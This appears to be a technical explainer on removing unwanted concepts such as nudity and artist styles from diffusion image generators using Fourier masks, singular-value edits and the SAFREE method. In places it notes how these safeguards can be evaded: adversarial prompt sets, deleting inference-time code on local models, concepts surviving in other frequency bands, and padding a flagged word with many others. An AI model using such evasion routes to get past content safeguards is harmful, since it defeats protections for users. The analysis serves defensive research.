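# Spectral and Frequency-Based Removal of Concepts from Image and Video Generators

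## How text-to-image generators work and what "spectral" means

Concept removal means changing an image or video generator, or its behaviour during generation, so that it stops producing a chosen subject, style or kind of content. The usual targets are nudity, violence and the styles of particular artists, which generators can produce because their training images contained them. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' description of the open image generator Stable Diffusion, says that the training set contains adult material and "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". Retraining on cleaned data would be the thorough remedy, but the original training took 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, according to the same card. Researchers therefore look for ways to change the finished model.

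Spectral methods for removing concepts split an array of numbers inside the generator into simple components, each with its own strength, and weaken the components that seem to carry the unwanted content. The term "spectral" covers two quite different ways of doing this. A Fourier transform splits a grid of image features into coarse and fine patterns, and singular value decomposition splits a matrix of weights into independent directions.

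### From noise to a picture

Nearly all large image and video generators now work on a compressed version of the image, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a small array called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into an image. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four channels, so a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, and most of what is lost is detail that a viewer would hardly notice.

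A second network, the denoiser, learns on these latents. Training takes the latent z₀ of a real image and mixes it with random noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The constant ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, commonly over 1,000 levels, so zₜ goes from a nearly clean latent to nearly pure noise. The denoiser receives zₜ, the level t and the caption, and predicts the noise ε. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

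Generation runs the other way, starting from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, a sampler subtracts part of that prediction, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the denoiser. Each round is called a denoising step, and the "early" steps are the noisy ones at the start. Rombach and colleagues mention using from 25 to 1,000 steps. In work on concept removal, *Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) used 30 steps, and *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured its method's running time with 100. After the last step, the decoder runs once to produce the image.

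### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector, called an embedding, for each token.

The embeddings reach the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. At each of these layers, every position in the grid of image features produces a query vector, and every token produces a key and a value. The layer computes

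softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token. The softmax turns a position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position then receives the values mixed in those proportions. With the prompt "a boat at sunset", positions in the lower middle might put most of their weight on "boat" and positions near the top on "sunset".

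Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, in units called heads. Bandara and colleagues count 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion v1.4. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) separate each head into two parts. The attention weights determine where a token has its effect, and the OV matrix, the product of the head's value and output matrices, determines what visual features the token contributes there. The attention weights change at every denoising step because the latent changes, but the OV matrix stays the same, so researchers can analyse it before the model has generated anything.

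The prompt's influence would still be rather weak without classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = ε(empty) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses this form of the guidance formula, while Ho and Salimans use a weight w, with s = 1 + w. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is s = 7.5. If one entry of the latent has a predicted noise of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Higher guidance makes individual images look better but reduces the variety among them. The developers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 dropped the caption from 10% of training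 examples so that the model could also predict noise for an empty prompt.

Guidance can undermine concept removal because it makes any faint trace of the concept left in the prompted prediction several times stronger. It also provides a crude way to remove concepts, called the negative prompt. The user replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted concept, and the same formula pushes the image away from that concept.

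### Two designs for the denoiser

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2 is a U-Net. Its encoder half processes the latent at progressively lower resolution, and its decoder half returns the result to the original resolution. These halves are separate from the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. The main path through both halves is called the backbone. Skip connections carry features directly from the encoder half to the decoder half. Experiments in *U-REPA* (2025) suggest that they make up for information lost when the resolution is reduced.

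Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, describe the U-Net as having four encoder blocks, a bottleneck, four decoder blocks, and twelve skip connections, three from each encoder block. These paths carry arrays called feature maps. For a 512 by 512 image, one feature map deep in the network has 1,280 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of values. Every decoder stage stacks the skip features next to the backbone features, so a method can adjust either set without changing the other. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion by Podell, English and colleagues (2023), keeps the U-Net but makes it three times larger and adds a second text encoder.

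Newer generators mostly use a diffusion transformer. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into small patches and treat each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a piece of a word. A latent of 32 by 32 by 4 with patches of 2 by 2 gives 256 tokens, which pass through a stack of identical blocks with no shrinking and no U-Net-style skip connections. Their model took class labels such as "malamute" as input. Its text-to-image successors usually use joint attention, which puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and lets every token attend to all the others. These successors include FLUX.1, Z-Image, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-Image, all listed in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026).

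Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, describe how attention works in FLUX. For a 512 by 512 image, the sequence holds 512 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, so the attention map has four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to image, and image to text. The block in which image tokens attend to text tokens replaces the cross-attention of a U-Net, but it has no separate layer, and prompt and image compete for the same attention weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal methods built around separate cross-attention transfer poorly. Frequency methods can still apply a Fourier transform to the image tokens, because these keep their places in a grid, but methods that filter a U-Net's skip connections can't be used because FLUX has no such connections.

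### Removing a direction by projection

An embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. A concept direction is a direction in which embeddings move when the concept is added to the prompt. To find one, Bae and colleagues take the embedding of "a mountain in Van Gogh style", averaged over its tokens, and subtract that of "a mountain". Yoon and colleagues encode a list of keywords for the concept and use the whole space that the resulting vectors span.

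Two dimensions are enough to show how removal works. Let the concept direction be c = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let a prompt have the embedding p = (2, 1). The overlap of the two is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The part of p that lies along c is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose overlap with c is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The concept part has gone and everything at right angles to it remains. For several concept vectors at once, placed as the columns of a matrix C, the same operation reads

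p′ = (I − P) p, with P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is.

Projection can also change harmless words. In the same example, suppose a harmless word has the embedding (1, 0). Its overlap with c is 0.6, so the projection moves it to (0.64, −0.48) and shortens it by a fifth. Only embeddings at exactly right angles to the concept direction stay the same. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so many more directions are at right angles to the concept, but words close in meaning to the target will still tend to lose part of their embeddings.

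### Spectral in space: the Fourier transform

Take a very small feature map with one channel, whose top row is 9, 5 and whose bottom row is 3, 3. A Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of fixed patterns. For a 2 by 2 map there are four:

- a flat pattern, the same everywhere, with strength 5 (the average);
- top against bottom, with strength 2;
- left against right, with strength 1;
- a checkerboard, with strength 1.

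Adding them back up restores the map. The top left cell is 5 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 and the bottom right cell is 5 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 3. (Software usually returns the strengths multiplied by the number of cells, here 20, 8, 4 and 4, and divides again on the way back.)

A mask is a table with one multiplier per pattern. The flat pattern is the lowest spatial frequency, so a mask that weakens low frequencies might multiply it by 0.5 and the other three by 1. The inverse transform then gives a top row of 6.5, 2.5 and a bottom row of 0.5, 0.5. The overall level drops, but the differences between neighbouring cells do not change. The opposite mask, which keeps the flat pattern and sets the rest to zero, turns every cell into 5 and removes all structure.

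A 16 by 16 map has 256 such patterns, from flat to a value that alternates from cell to cell, and the mask needs a cutoff between low and high frequencies. *FreeU* (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a method for improving image quality, multiplies every frequency within a chosen radius of zero by one factor and leaves the rest unchanged. Yoon and colleagues later used a low-frequency mask in a safety method. "High" and "low" are relative to the grid. On a 16 by 16 map of a 512-pixel image, each cell stands for about 32 pixels, so even the finest pattern the map can hold repeats only about every 64 pixels.

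### Spectral in algebra: singular directions

The other kind of spectrum belongs to a matrix. Let a toy OV matrix W have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It takes a two-number text embedding and returns two visual features, so the embedding (1, 0) becomes (3, 1). Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

Each term takes the part of the input along u, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along v. The input directions u₁ and u₂ are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions v₁ and v₂. For this W, the first singular direction has σ₁ = 4 and points along (1, 1), and the second has σ₂ = 2 and points along (1, −1). W is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) plus the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

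Deleting the second direction leaves only the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). An embedding along (1, 1) still gives (4, 4), but one along (1, −1), which used to give (2, −2), now gives (0, 0). The mixed embedding (1, 0) gives (2, 2) instead of (3, 1). If (1, −1) were the direction of a concept, this head could no longer turn that concept into visual features. The effect is the same as projecting (1, −1) out of every embedding before it enters this head, except that other heads still receive the full embedding. Bae and colleagues also allow partial removal by multiplying the chosen terms by a factor α. A value of 0 deletes the terms, 1 leaves them unchanged, and anything above 1 strengthens them.

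The toy matrix is symmetric, so its input and output directions are the same. In a real OV matrix, the input directions lie in the space of text embeddings and the output directions in the space of image features.

Singular directions and spatial frequencies are different things. The rows and columns of an OV matrix stand for entries of an embedding and channels of a feature map, not positions in an image. Deleting a singular direction therefore changes what a word contributes wherever attention places it, in both broad shapes and fine texture, whereas a Fourier mask changes patterns of a certain coarseness, whichever word produced them. A large singular value also does not correspond to a low frequency. The two are linked in image compression by singular value decomposition, where the strongest components keep the main content and the weak ones hold high-frequency noise, because the matrix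 is the picture itself, with pixel positions along both sides. Bae and colleagues compare one of their analyses to this kind of compression, but the link does not carry over to a matrix of attention weights.

### Training, editing once, or acting during generation

Removal methods can use either kind of spectrum at different stages. Bandara and colleagues sort removal methods into three families. Training-based methods adjust the weights gradually, over many examples, until the concept stops appearing. Closed-form methods compute new weights in a single step from a formula. Inference-time methods leave the stored weights unchanged and alter embeddings, features or guidance while the model generates each image.

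Yoon and colleagues timed examples of all three approaches on a single graphics processor, with nudity as the target. ESD, a training-based method, needed about 4,500 seconds and changed 95% of the model's weights. UCE, a closed-form edit of cross-attention, took about one second and changed 2%. Both then produced an image in 6.78 seconds. SLD-Max, the strongest setting of a guidance-based method, needed no preparation and changed no weights, but took 9.82 seconds per image.

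The line between inference-time methods and weight edits is not always firm. Bandara and colleagues count the deletion of singular directions as an inference-time method, since the operator can switch it off at will. But if the deletion is the same at every denoising step, the operator could also save the altered matrix and ship it as a one-time edit. The choice matters most when outsiders have direct access to the model. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts and see images but cannot alter the weights or the defence. That assumption fails for an open model on a user's own computer, where a safeguard that runs during generation is usually a piece of code the user can delete.

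### Measuring removal and its cost

The standard measure of removal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which the unwanted concept still appears. Some papers print it as a fraction and others as a percentage. For nudity, researchers generate an image for each prompt and check it with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. Bae et al. and Bandara et al. both count an attack as successful when the detector's score reaches 0.6. A lower ASR is better, but an image too garbled for NudeNet to find a body in it also counts as safe, so papers report ASR alongside measures of image quality.

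FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. A classifier network turns every image into a vector of features, and FID measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie, from their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the generated images are more like the reference set, which differs between papers. Peebles and Xie compare 50,000 generated images with real photographs, and their best model scores 2.27. Yoon and colleagues compare about 1,000 images from each altered model with images from the unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4, and get values between 23 and 55. Their FID measures how far a removal method has moved the model from its old behaviour, rather than image quality. Small samples also raise FID.

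The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP encodes each as a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. Most removal papers compute it on captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, to check that harmless prompts still work. The useful range is narrow. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the unaltered model scores 31.3 and the worst of the altered ones scores 28.5. The score also changes little when an image loses fine detail, because a boat with smeared rigging is still recognisably a boat.

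TIFA checks in more detail how well an image matches its prompt. A language model derives questions from the prompt ("is there a boat?", "what colour is it?"), a second model answers them from the image, and the TIFA score is the share of correct answers. Unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 0.803 in tests by Yoon and colleagues.

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them, with higher values meaning a greater difference. To test style removal, researchers generate images from the same prompts before and after the edit. They want a high LPIPS on prompts that name the removed artist and a low one on prompts that name other artists. However, an image can change enough to score highly and still keep the artist's style. When Yoon and colleagues used UCE to remove Van Gogh's style, LPIPS was 0.25 on Van Gogh prompts and 0.05 on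 the rest, which made the edit look well targeted. But when GPT-4o was asked to pick the artist from five names, it still recognised Van Gogh in 95% of the images, the same rate as before the edit.

Five sets of test prompts recur in this literature. I2P consists of ordinary user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. P4D, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk contain adversarial prompts, meant to get unwanted content past a safeguard. Ring-A-Bell comes in three versions, labelled K16, K38 and K77. ASR varies greatly between the sets even for a model with no safeguard. For unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4, Yoon and colleagues report an ASR of 17.8% on I2P, 69.7% on UnlearnDiffAtk, 83.1% on Ring-A-Bell, 95.7% on MMA-Diffusion and 98.7% on P4D. Other papers report different baselines for the same model on sets of the same name, so a removal method's ASR is hard to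 interpret without the baseline from the same paper.

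## What low and high frequencies carry in a diffusion model

Removing a concept with a Fourier mask starts with deciding which frequencies to weaken. It is fairly settled that in photographs, low frequencies carry layout, broad shapes and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. This is only roughly true of the latents and feature maps that diffusion models mostly work on. *FreSca* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs with their latents and found that the high frequencies of a latent still contain object contours and characteristic textures. The useful cutoff also differs, because most edges and textures vanish from a photograph's high band once the cutoff passes about 10% of the frequency radius, while a latent's high band still shows structure at 50%.

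### Coarse shapes come first

Diffusion models usually settle the layout of an image before its details, because of the kind of noise in their training. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, write the signal-to-noise ratio of frequency i at noise level t as

SNRₜ(i) = ᾱₜ · Cᵢ / (1 − ᾱₜ)

where ᾱₜ is the constant from the noising formula and Cᵢ is the variance of that frequency across the training images. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, but natural images vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 100 for a low frequency and 0.1 for a high one. Signal and noise are then equally strong at ᾱₜ ≈ 0.01 for the low frequency and at ᾱₜ ≈ 0.91 for the high one. Since ᾱₜ climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 during generation, the low frequency emerges from the noise near the start and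 the high one near the end.

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) saw this order in Stable Diffusion v1.5. In one 50-step example, the cross-attention maps of individual words already had recognisable shapes after about ten steps. They also found that the prompt has most of its effect in the early steps. Removing it from the later steps barely changed the images and reduced computation by at least a quarter.

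Huang and colleagues measured the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, which is the signal that guidance amplifies, and found that it generally grows over the steps and spreads from low frequencies to all of them. This complicates the preceding result, which might suggest that a concept enters the image mainly through low frequencies. A calculation by Wu, Fan and colleagues (2024) for *FreeDiff*, their image-editing method, helps reconcile the two results. In a typical 50-step run, guidance at noise level 981 (out of 1,000) enters the final latent with a weight of 1.25, and guidance at level 181 with a weight of only 0.046. The prompt still affects fine detail late in the process, but guidance at each late step has little effect on the final latent.

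Diffusion models do not have to generate coarse content before fine content. Falck and colleagues trained models with noise that obscures all frequencies at the same rate, and these models generated both together. In one matched comparison, they scored slightly better than standard models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (FID 13.6 against 13.9), but worse on faces (10.4 against 6.6). With a different noise schedule, the scores on faces were almost equal. A removal method that depends on the coarse-to-fine order might therefore fail on a model trained with another kind of noise.

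### FreeU and the U-Net's two streams

Si and colleagues designed FreeU to improve image quality and ran no safety tests on it. They first split the intermediate image at every denoising step into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. The low-frequency part changed slowly from step to step, while the high-frequency part changed much more.

They then multiplied the two inputs of the U-Net's decoder stages by constants, b for the backbone features and s for the skip features. Raising b visibly improved the images and reduced their high-frequency content, while changing s made almost no difference. The skip features held mostly high frequencies, so Si and colleagues concluded that the backbone does most of the denoising and that the fine detail from the skip connections can interfere with it.

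A larger b had side effects, however. Applied evenly, it smoothed textures away and could oversaturate colours. FreeU therefore scales only half of the backbone channels, and it varies the factor by position:

α = 1 + (b − 1) · (x̄ − min) / (max − min)

Here x̄ is the average of all channels at that position, and the minimum and maximum are taken over the whole map. The factor is 1 where the average is lowest and b where it is highest, so the boost follows the structure of the image.

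FreeU further corrects for smoothing with a Fourier step that applies the factor s only to skip-map frequencies below a cutoff, so fine detail makes up a larger share of what the skip connections deliver. Scaling the whole skip map by s would also weaken fine detail, which the stronger backbone already suppresses. In a study with 35 participants, images with FreeU won about 85% of the votes for quality and 86% for matching the prompt.

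Safety methods thus borrowed a step that was meant to protect texture, and it acts on features that already have little low-frequency content. The step is unlikely to remove a concept by itself.

### Cross-attention also moves from coarse to fine

Oh and Park (2026), in *Attention Frequency Modulation*, looked for the same progression in the layers through which the prompt enters. At each position, they averaged the eight largest attention weights to map how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens. They then took the Fourier transform of this map and recorded the share of its power above a cutoff frequency. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, that share rose over the 50 denoising steps. The rise was steadiest in the encoder half of the U-Net and held across prompts and random seeds.

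They also tried to steer the progression by changing the attention scores before the softmax. Their schedule boosted low frequencies by up to 20% at the start and high frequencies by up to 20% at the end. In the last steps, the attention maps became coarser, not finer as one would expect. The high-frequency share in the encoder fell in 98–99% of the paired runs, by 0.04 to 0.06 on average. The softmax divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so boosting a frequency in the scores need not boost it in the weights. Anyone who places a mask inside a network should therefore measure its effect downstream, because the effect can even be the opposite of what the mask suggests.

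The edit changed the images, with an average LPIPS of 0.237 between edited and unedited versions on COCO captions. In 78% of pairs, the fine detail changed more than a blurred version of the image did. However, Oh and Park warn that their attention maps are proxies that do not directly measure the frequencies, object layout or semantic detail of the finished image. The maps also pool all tokens, so they can't show at what scale a single word such as "nude" has its effect.

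### The same cutoff takes different things from different images

*SEGA* (Rajabi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a paper on getting diffusion transformers to produce images larger than those in their training data, reports that the latent's spectrum shifts as the image emerges from noise. The spectrum also depends on the subject, so a foggy lake and a busy market have different spectra at the same step. These findings give reason to doubt a fixed mask's assumption that the split between low and high frequencies means much the same for every image and step.

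The method measures the latent's spectrum at each step and uses it to adjust the attention. The model's position signals have long and short wavelengths, and the method strengthens those whose matching frequencies are weak. On FLUX at 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, replacing a fixed adjustment with this adaptive one lowered FID from 162.9 to 150.1 and raised ImageReward, an automatic estimate of human preference, from 0.66 to 1.26. Boosting only the low frequencies, only the high ones, or all of them by the same amount damaged structure or detail in different ways.

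These experiments did not test concept removal, but a fixed removal mask has the same problem. A low-frequency mask removes most of the visible content of the foggy lake and a smaller part of the market. Huang and colleagues partly address this by choosing, at each step, the smallest radius that contains a set share of the signal's total magnitude. In their SDXL example, the adaptive cutoff followed the prompt more closely than a fixed one, although they judged this by eye.

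### Does a band hold a concept?

The evidence so far supports a rough division in which low frequencies carry structure and high frequencies carry detail. Removing a concept by frequency requires a stronger separation, with most of the concept inside one band and most of the rest of the picture outside it.

*Factorized Diffusion* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against this. At every denoising step, its method predicts the noise once for each of two prompts, then combines the low frequencies of one prediction with the high frequencies of the other. The resulting image can look like a panda from a distance and a mountain landscape up close. Using three bands, the method also fitted three subjects into one image. A single band can evidently hold a recognisable version of a subject, so a removal method that weakens one band may leave the concept visible in another.

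Geng and colleagues acknowledge that such images are unusual. The images work best with flexible subjects such as houseplants, and very good ones are rare. The method also needs a model that works directly on pixels, because filtering Stable Diffusion's latents produced noticeable artefacts. In ordinary pictures a concept may well be carried more by one frequency band than the other, but a safety method that relies on this offers weak protection against people who search for unusual prompts.

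None of these studies measured nudity by frequency, so its frequency content has to be inferred from its visual components. Wu and colleagues associate changes of pose and shape with low frequencies, and changes of identity or texture with high ones. By that account, the pose, the outline of the body and large areas of skin colour are mostly low-frequency, while smaller anatomical details are higher. The low-frequency content is also much the same for a clothed person in the same pose, or for a sand dune of a similar colour. Shrinking a figure to an eighth of its height multiplies its spatial frequencies by eight, so content that was low-frequency may then lie above the cutoff.

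Low frequencies carry an object's shape, and high frequencies carry its texture. When Huang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the guidance signal, the structure of the image stayed almost intact. When they kept only the high frequencies, the images still had textures typical of a dragon, a cloud or a mountain. In *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales*, Sadat, Vontobel and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of guidance separately in each band. More guidance in either band improved the match to the prompt, but the low band had the larger effect. The low band is therefore probably the better single target for removing an object, although it also carries everything else the user asked for.

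A painting style has both low-frequency and high-frequency parts. *StyleDecoupler* (2026), a method for separating style from content, describes style as a combination of form, colour and composition, all of which have a large low-frequency part. Brushwork adds fine texture. *UniCSG* (2026), a style-transfer system, accordingly first combines content and style in the coarse structure and then reconstructs the detail. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, found that style words often affect backgrounds and textured areas while content words affect objects, but the degree of separation varied with the prompt and the style. Geng and colleagues suspect from their results that oil paintings and watercolours tend to lack high frequencies. If so, weakening the high band to remove a painter's style could make the image look more like a painting.

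Masking a fixed frequency band can't single out a concept that spans several bands. Suppose a concept has 60% of its energy in the low band and 40% in the high band, while the rest of the image has 80% and 20%. (These numbers are invented, but the low band does dominate most natural images.) A mask that halves low-frequency amplitudes cuts their energy to a quarter. The concept then keeps 15 + 40 = 55% of its energy, while the rest of the image keeps only 20 + 20 = 40%, so the harmless content loses more than the target. Weakening the high band instead would remove less of the harmless content than of the concept in this example, but most of the concept would survive.

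A frequency mask is selective only to the extent that images with and without the concept have different spectra, and the spectra of a naked and a clothed figure may hardly differ. A removal method therefore needs some other way to identify the concept. SAFREE, for example, also projects the concept out of the prompt's embeddings, while DuMo trains the model to erase it in chosen frequencies.

### Signs of a badly chosen band

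Waxy skin, fur or foliage suggests that too little high-frequency content is getting through. In FreeU the cause was an overly strong backbone, and Sadat and colleagues also lost detail when they set high-frequency guidance too low. Blurred or repeating textures in a very large image may instead come from attention spread too thinly over the grid, as Rajabi and colleagues found.

A colour shift usually means the low band has changed. Sadat and colleagues found that too much low-frequency guidance oversaturated colours and made images less varied. A low-frequency mask normally weakens the flat pattern too, which can change the overall tone of an image. Oh and Park suggest an option in their method that leaves this pattern unchanged. They also note that a mask with an abrupt cutoff can produce faint ripples, which a gradual transition reduces.

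If an edit moves objects or changes the background along with the target, it is probably too strong at low frequencies. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary prompt-guided edits made larger low-frequency changes than more carefully targeted ones, and also made unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture.

The usual scores can miss these effects. When Oh and Park ran FreeU on COCO captions, the images differed from the originals by an LPIPS of 0.30, but the CLIP score only fell from 31.8 to 30.7. FID can miss differences at high frequencies. Falck and colleagues found that a standard model and the model with equalised noise had similar overall FID scores. Yet a simple classifier could use high frequencies to tell the standard model's images from real ones with 62–65% accuracy, compared with about 52% for the equalised-noise model.

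## Reweighting low frequencies during generation

SAFREE (Yoon et al., ICLR 2025) weakens low frequencies while the model generates an image. It does this in its last step, which uses a Fourier transform. SAFREE first looks for words in the prompt that lead towards the unwanted concept, projects the concept out of their embeddings, and decides how many denoising steps will use the altered prompt. The Fourier step depends on these earlier steps because it compares features from the original prompt with features from the altered one.

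The method changes no weights, and the operator can use a different list of concepts for each image. Yoon and colleagues want this flexibility partly because people differ in what they need to avoid. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder might find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing, and retraining a model for each such person would be impractical.

### Finding the words that lead to the concept

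The operator starts with a list of keywords, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The embeddings of these keywords span what Yoon and colleagues call the toxic subspace, and P is the projection onto it, as in the earlier formula. Working with embeddings has an advantage over a list of banned words because even an adversarial prompt that looks like gibberish has to pass through the same text encoder to affect the image.

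SAFREE then leaves out one token at a time. For token i it averages the embeddings of all the other tokens, which gives a vector p̄ᵢ, and computes the part of that average outside the subspace:

dᵢ = (I − P) p̄ᵢ

If removing a token moves the rest of the prompt away from the subspace, the token was probably pulling the prompt towards it. SAFREE flags token i when the length of dᵢ is more than 1 + α times the average length for the other tokens, with α = 0.01. Suppose a four-token prompt gives lengths of 5.0, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.0. For the third token, the other lengths average 5.0, so the threshold is 5.05 and SAFREE flags it. For each of the other tokens, the threshold is about 5.12, so SAFREE does not flag them.

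This test compares the words of a prompt only with one another, so it can flag words in a harmless caption and may flag none in a prompt whose words are all equally close to the concept. Prompt length also matters, because removing one token from a long prompt barely changes the average. If a token's component outside the subspace points the same way as the average, it must be about 8% weaker than average for the token to be flagged in a ten-token prompt, and about 58% weaker in a 60-token prompt. A user might therefore be able to hide a word by surrounding it with many others.

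Yoon and colleagues checked their distance measure on whole prompts. Ring-A-Bell prompts mostly lay closer to the nudity subspace than COCO captions did, and they also had higher NudeNet nudity scores. But adversarial prompts should be fairly easy to tell apart from everyday captions, and the check doesn't show how well SAFREE picks single words out of an ordinary prompt, such as one about a life-drawing class.

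### Projecting the concept out of flagged words

The simplest treatment of a flagged token would be to replace it with the embedding of empty text. Yoon and colleagues argue that this breaks up the prompt and makes the image worse. They use two projections instead:

p_proj = R (I − P) p

The factor I − P removes the part of the embedding that lies in the toxic subspace. R then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages p̄ᵢ to keep the denoiser's input consistent with the original prompt. SAFREE leaves the embeddings of unflagged tokens unchanged.

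The second projection can put back part of what the first removed. Take the earlier concept direction (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt whose embeddings all lie along (1, 0). The first projection moves (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which has no overlap with the concept. The second moves it back onto the prompt's line, to (0.64, 0), where the overlap is 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.384, down from 0.6 originally. In this extreme case, SAFREE shortens the embedding without changing its direction. A real prompt spans many more dimensions, so the result will be less extreme, but some of the concept will usually remain.

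### How many steps use the altered prompt

Filtering the prompt at every denoising step could change harmless images more than necessary. SAFREE therefore has a rule, called self-validating filtering, that sets the number of filtered steps from the angle between the original and the projected embeddings:

t′ = γ · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Yoon and colleagues set γ to 10 throughout. The model receives the altered prompt when t is at most t′ rounded to a whole number, and the original prompt otherwise.

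If the projection barely changes the prompt and the cosine is 0.9, then t′ is 10 × sigmoid(0.1) = 5.25, which rounds to 5 steps. A cosine of 0.5 gives 6 steps, and a cosine of 0 gives 7. The lowest possible cosine, −1, would give 9, but that case should not arise because an orthogonal projection never turns a vector by more than a right angle. (The second projection makes no difference here, since the prompt's tokens already lie in the space it projects onto.) As printed, then, the rule is likely to give 5 to 7 steps, so it adapts little between the mildest and the most explicit prompt. In a run of 100 steps, the altered prompt would be used for 5% to 7% of them.

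The rule makes sense only if t counts steps from the noisy start. If t were the noise level, which falls towards zero, SAFREE would filter only the last few steps, when the prompt has little influence. The ablation results below also fit t being a step count, because projection is nearly as effective with the rule as without it.

### The Fourier step

Filtering the prompt may not be enough. *DTVI (2026)*, a more recent two-stage method, argues that any unsafe meaning left in the text embeddings can still enter through cross-attention and steer the image features over many steps. Its second stage weakens an unsafe direction in the cross-attention features. SAFREE's second stage, which Yoon and colleagues call latent re-attention, also acts on the image side, but it works on frequencies.

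Write q for the embeddings that come out of the step rule and h for a feature map inside the denoiser. SAFREE computes the feature map with each version of the prompt, takes the Fourier transform of both, and keeps only the low frequencies by means of a mask b:

F(p) = b ⊙ FFT(h(p))

F(q) = b ⊙ FFT(h(q))

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and b is 1 for low frequencies and 0 elsewhere. SAFREE then goes through the coefficients one at a time:

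F′ᵢ = s · F(q)ᵢ if F(q)ᵢ > F(p)ᵢ

F′ᵢ = F(q)ᵢ otherwise

with s below 1. An inverse transform turns F′ back into a feature map. Suppose a coefficient is 5 with the original prompt and 8 with the filtered one, and s is 0.9. The filtered value is larger, so it drops to 7.2. If the filtered value were 4, it would stay at 4. Once the model has gone back to the original prompt, p and q are the same and so are their coefficients, which means the Fourier step switches itself off along with the projection.

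The published description partly contradicts this equation. Yoon and colleagues write that they weaken the filtered prompt's low-frequency features "when their values are lower in magnitude than those from" the original prompt, which would leave the 8 unchanged and reduce the 4 to 3.6. But in the preceding sentence they say they aim to weaken the low-frequency features that the filtered prompt accentuates, which agrees with the equation.

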